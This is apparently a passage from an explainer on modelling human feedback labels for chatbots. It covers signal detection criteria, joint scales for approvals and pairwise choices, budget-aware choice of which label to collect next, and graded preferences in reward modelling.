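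Temperature moved the criterion as predicted, but it also changed sensitivity. The area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest. A larger area didn't mean more correct answers, though. One model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%, while its ROC area on the same questions rose because the evidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

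Cacioli's explanation is that a higher temperature changes the answers themselves. In a light-detection experiment, the flashes stay the same however strict the observer is, but in Cacioli's study the items being judged changed along with the criterion. Laubrock's prompts left the texts unchanged, which may be why the separation held much better in that study. Approval buttons are closer to Cacioli's case, because a chatbot update changes the responses and may also change users' moods. A rise in approvals can therefore combine both effects.

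Telling the models to be strict or lenient didn't work well either. In Cacioli's study, the strict instruction barely moved the criterion, made the two assistant models refuse 8% to 11% of questions, and reduced their sensitivity.

The area theorem's link between ratings and choices also did not hold. Cacioli measured a d_a of 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct using the evidence for its own answers, but the model picked the right answer from four options 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.31. One likely reason is that the two tests used different wrong answers, whereas the theorem requires the same signals and noise in both tasks. A model assigns high probability to its own mistakes, so they are hard to distinguish from correct answers, but the wrong options in the choice test did not come from the model.

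Neither study had models judge the quality of chatbot responses, and both used small models. The studies support checking a model judge's criterion and sensitivity separately, but their numbers may not apply to a judge with a different task.

### One quality scale for both labels

Approvals and choices can share a single quality scale. A joint model uses the same μ for both:

P(approve A) = Φ(b₀(μ_A − c))

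P(A over B) = Φ(b₁(μ_A − μ_B))

b₀ and b₁ measure how accurate each kind of label is. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues combined the two kinds in *From Pairwise Comparisons and Rating to a Unified Quality Scale* (2020). According to Goldberger and Rudi, that paper showed that one scale can fit human data well as long as b₀ and b₁ can differ. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) uses a similar model, with Bradley–Terry choices, to measure the quality of compressed video.

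In the signal detection model, b₁ is 1/√2 and b₀ is 1/√(1 + σ²), where σ is the criterion noise. The ratio b₀/b₁ is therefore √2 if the criterion never moves and 1 if it is as noisy as perception. We could measure criterion noise by estimating b₀ and b₁ from the same people, provided they look for the same qualities in both tasks.

Forced choices can also show a developer how strict two groups of raters are when the groups never labelled the same response. In the earlier example without the kneading response, the strict raters saw only the yeast response and the lenient raters saw only the flour response. If other people compare the two and choose the yeast response 76% of the time, it must be better by 1 unit. The approval rates made it look 1 unit worse, so the strict raters' criterion must be 2 units higher than the lenient raters'.

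Some joint models can't use such incomplete data. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) notes that an earlier model for rankings and ratings couldn't handle choices between two items, or judges who had seen different sets of items.

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat every rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose quality serves as the criterion. They estimate this quality along with those of the real items. Since only differences in quality can be inferred from the labels, they set the zero point by assuming beforehand that the qualities and the criterion are probably near zero. All raters share one criterion, so the method doesn't correct for some raters being stricter than others.

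In the first simulation, each rating and each choice cost the same, and the computer picked at random which of 100 items to ask about. Ratings alone, choices alone and an even mixture recovered the true scores almost equally well, though choices alone did slightly better, so mixing the two had no advantage in itself.

Fageot and colleagues then changed the task so that accuracy about the best items counted most, a few items were far better or worse than the rest, and a choice used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The simulation collected ratings first and used them to decide which items to compare. Combining ratings and choices now consistently worked better than using either alone. In the most striking case, accuracy rose from about 0.6 (out of 1) with either label alone to over 0.9 with both, and giving choices anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget worked about equally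 well.

Ratings identify the good items with little labeling effort, but they compare every item with the same criterion, so they distinguish poorly among the best items, which are all far above it. Choices can compare those items directly. The size of the gain shouldn't be taken too literally, because the same budget would have covered 1,000 ratings of every item.

### Choosing what to ask next

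Goldberger and Rudi start from much smaller budgets. To pick, say, the best 4 of 160 items, their method decides after each label what to ask next. It keeps an estimate of every item's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is. Each round has four steps:

1. Set a quality cut-off so that the expected number of items above it equals the number to be picked.
2. For each item, calculate the expected loss from putting it on the wrong side. For an item that is currently selected, this is how far below the cut-off it can be expected to fall, counting zero when it is above.
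3. For every possible approval rating and every possible choice, calculate how much the label would reduce the total expected loss per unit of cost.
4. Ask for the label with the largest reduction, and update the estimates.

Suppose the estimates of two selected items each have a standard deviation of 1. An item 0.2 above the cut-off then has an expected loss of 0.31, while one 3 above has an expected loss of less than 0.001. Most questions are therefore about items near the cut-off. A choice can also change the estimates of items that weren't in it. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, then a win for B over C raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for D.

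Near the end of the budget, the method switches to a simpler rule that picks the label with the largest expected immediate improvement to the final selection. Using this rule from the start would work badly because a single thumbs up or down often can't change which items are on top, in which case the rule gives every label a value of zero.

In the simulations, approvals were right 75% of the time and choices 85%. Each approval used 1 unit of the budget, each choice used 2 or 3, and the budget was 4 units per item. In a typical case, the method mostly collected approvals in the first half, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to choices between items near the cut-off.

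Goldberger and Rudi measured how much total quality each method lost by picking the wrong items. Approvals alone lost 1.34 to 15.9 times as much as the full method, which mixes approvals and choices. Choices alone did about as well as the full method when each choice used 2 units of the budget. When each choice used 3 units, the loss rose by 57% to 167% for choices alone and by 43% to 88% for the full method. A fixed schedule that spent half the budget on approvals and the rest on choices lost more than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, but never by more than 29%, so a developer could get much of the benefit without programming the full method.

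These settings favor forced choices. In the signal detection model, accuracies of 75% and 85% would mean that the criterion varies about 1.7 times as much as perception does. Approvals would be more informative if raters had steadier criteria.

The method assumes that all raters share one known criterion, and Goldberger and Rudi tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. When half the raters were stricter than assumed and half more lenient, the change in loss ranged from −7% to +3%, which could be chance. Each label came from a random rater, so the differences in strictness acted as noise. When every rater was more lenient than assumed, the loss rose by 27% with 80 items and by 22% with 160. Lenient raters approve most of the leading items, which may be why their approvals help less in picking the best one.

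The largest errors came from underestimating the raters' accuracy. When approvals were 85% accurate and choices 90%, the loss was up to 74% higher than when the method was given these accuracies. The method spent money on choices too early and rated too few of the other items.

All the raters were simulated. Goldberger and Rudi leave estimating each rater's criterion during the process to future work, so their method would still give misleading results if strict raters systematically saw some items and lenient raters saw others.

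### Recording more with each choice

A developer can also keep more information by changing the question. In a graded choice, the rater says whether A is much better, slightly better or about the same. The rater needs cut-offs again, but they apply to the difference between two responses. With a cut-off of t for "much better",

P(A is much better) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B − t)/√2)

If the yeast response is one unit better than the flour response, a rater with a cut-off of t = 1 calls it much better 50% of the time, and a rater with t = 2 does so 24% of the time. Raters can therefore disagree about how strong a preference is just because their cut-offs differ. The cut-offs don't affect which response they prefer, except where a rater calls a small difference a tie.

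Developers don't always use the grades they collect. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team recorded four strengths of preference, then merged the strongest two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a probability. "Slightly better" might count as a 75% chance that A is better, and a tie as 50%. The reward model then learns to predict these probabilities instead of definite wins and losses.

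They trained small reward models on three versions of the same data and tested them on a separate benchmark. The Llama model was right 76.7% of the time with plain choices, 80.2% when ties were possible and 81.0% with five grades. The Gemma model scored 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On new examples from the training dataset, all versions scored within half a percentage point of one another.

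The grades in this experiment came from an existing reward model, so "slightly better" meant the same thing every time. People would use the words less consistently. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, but didn't test whether raters can follow that instruction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal regression, a statistical method that places cut-offs between neighbouring grades, so nobody has to assign each grade a probability by hand.

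Grades still don't show whether either response is any good. For that, a developer can add a "both bad" option, which works like Rho and Lee's option to reject all the responses. If the rater uses it whenever both responses fall below the criterion, then

P(both bad) = Φ(c − μ_A) × Φ(c − μ_B)

For the two bread responses, this is the share of pairs that would get two thumbs down, which is 21% from the lenient rater (c = 0.5) and 65% from the strict one (c = 1.5). Unlike a choice alone, the option would show if both responses got worse.

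If raters can answer "both bad" instead of choosing, the strict rater says which response is better in only 35% of pairs, and which pairs those are depends on the criterion. It is safer to ask first which response is better and then whether the better one is good enough. A "no" to the second question means that both are bad. Fageot and colleagues note that reading often takes most of the effort of judging a text, and a rater who has just chosen has already done the reading. The second answer still depends on c, so a developer who wants to compare it across raters needs shared responses for that question too.
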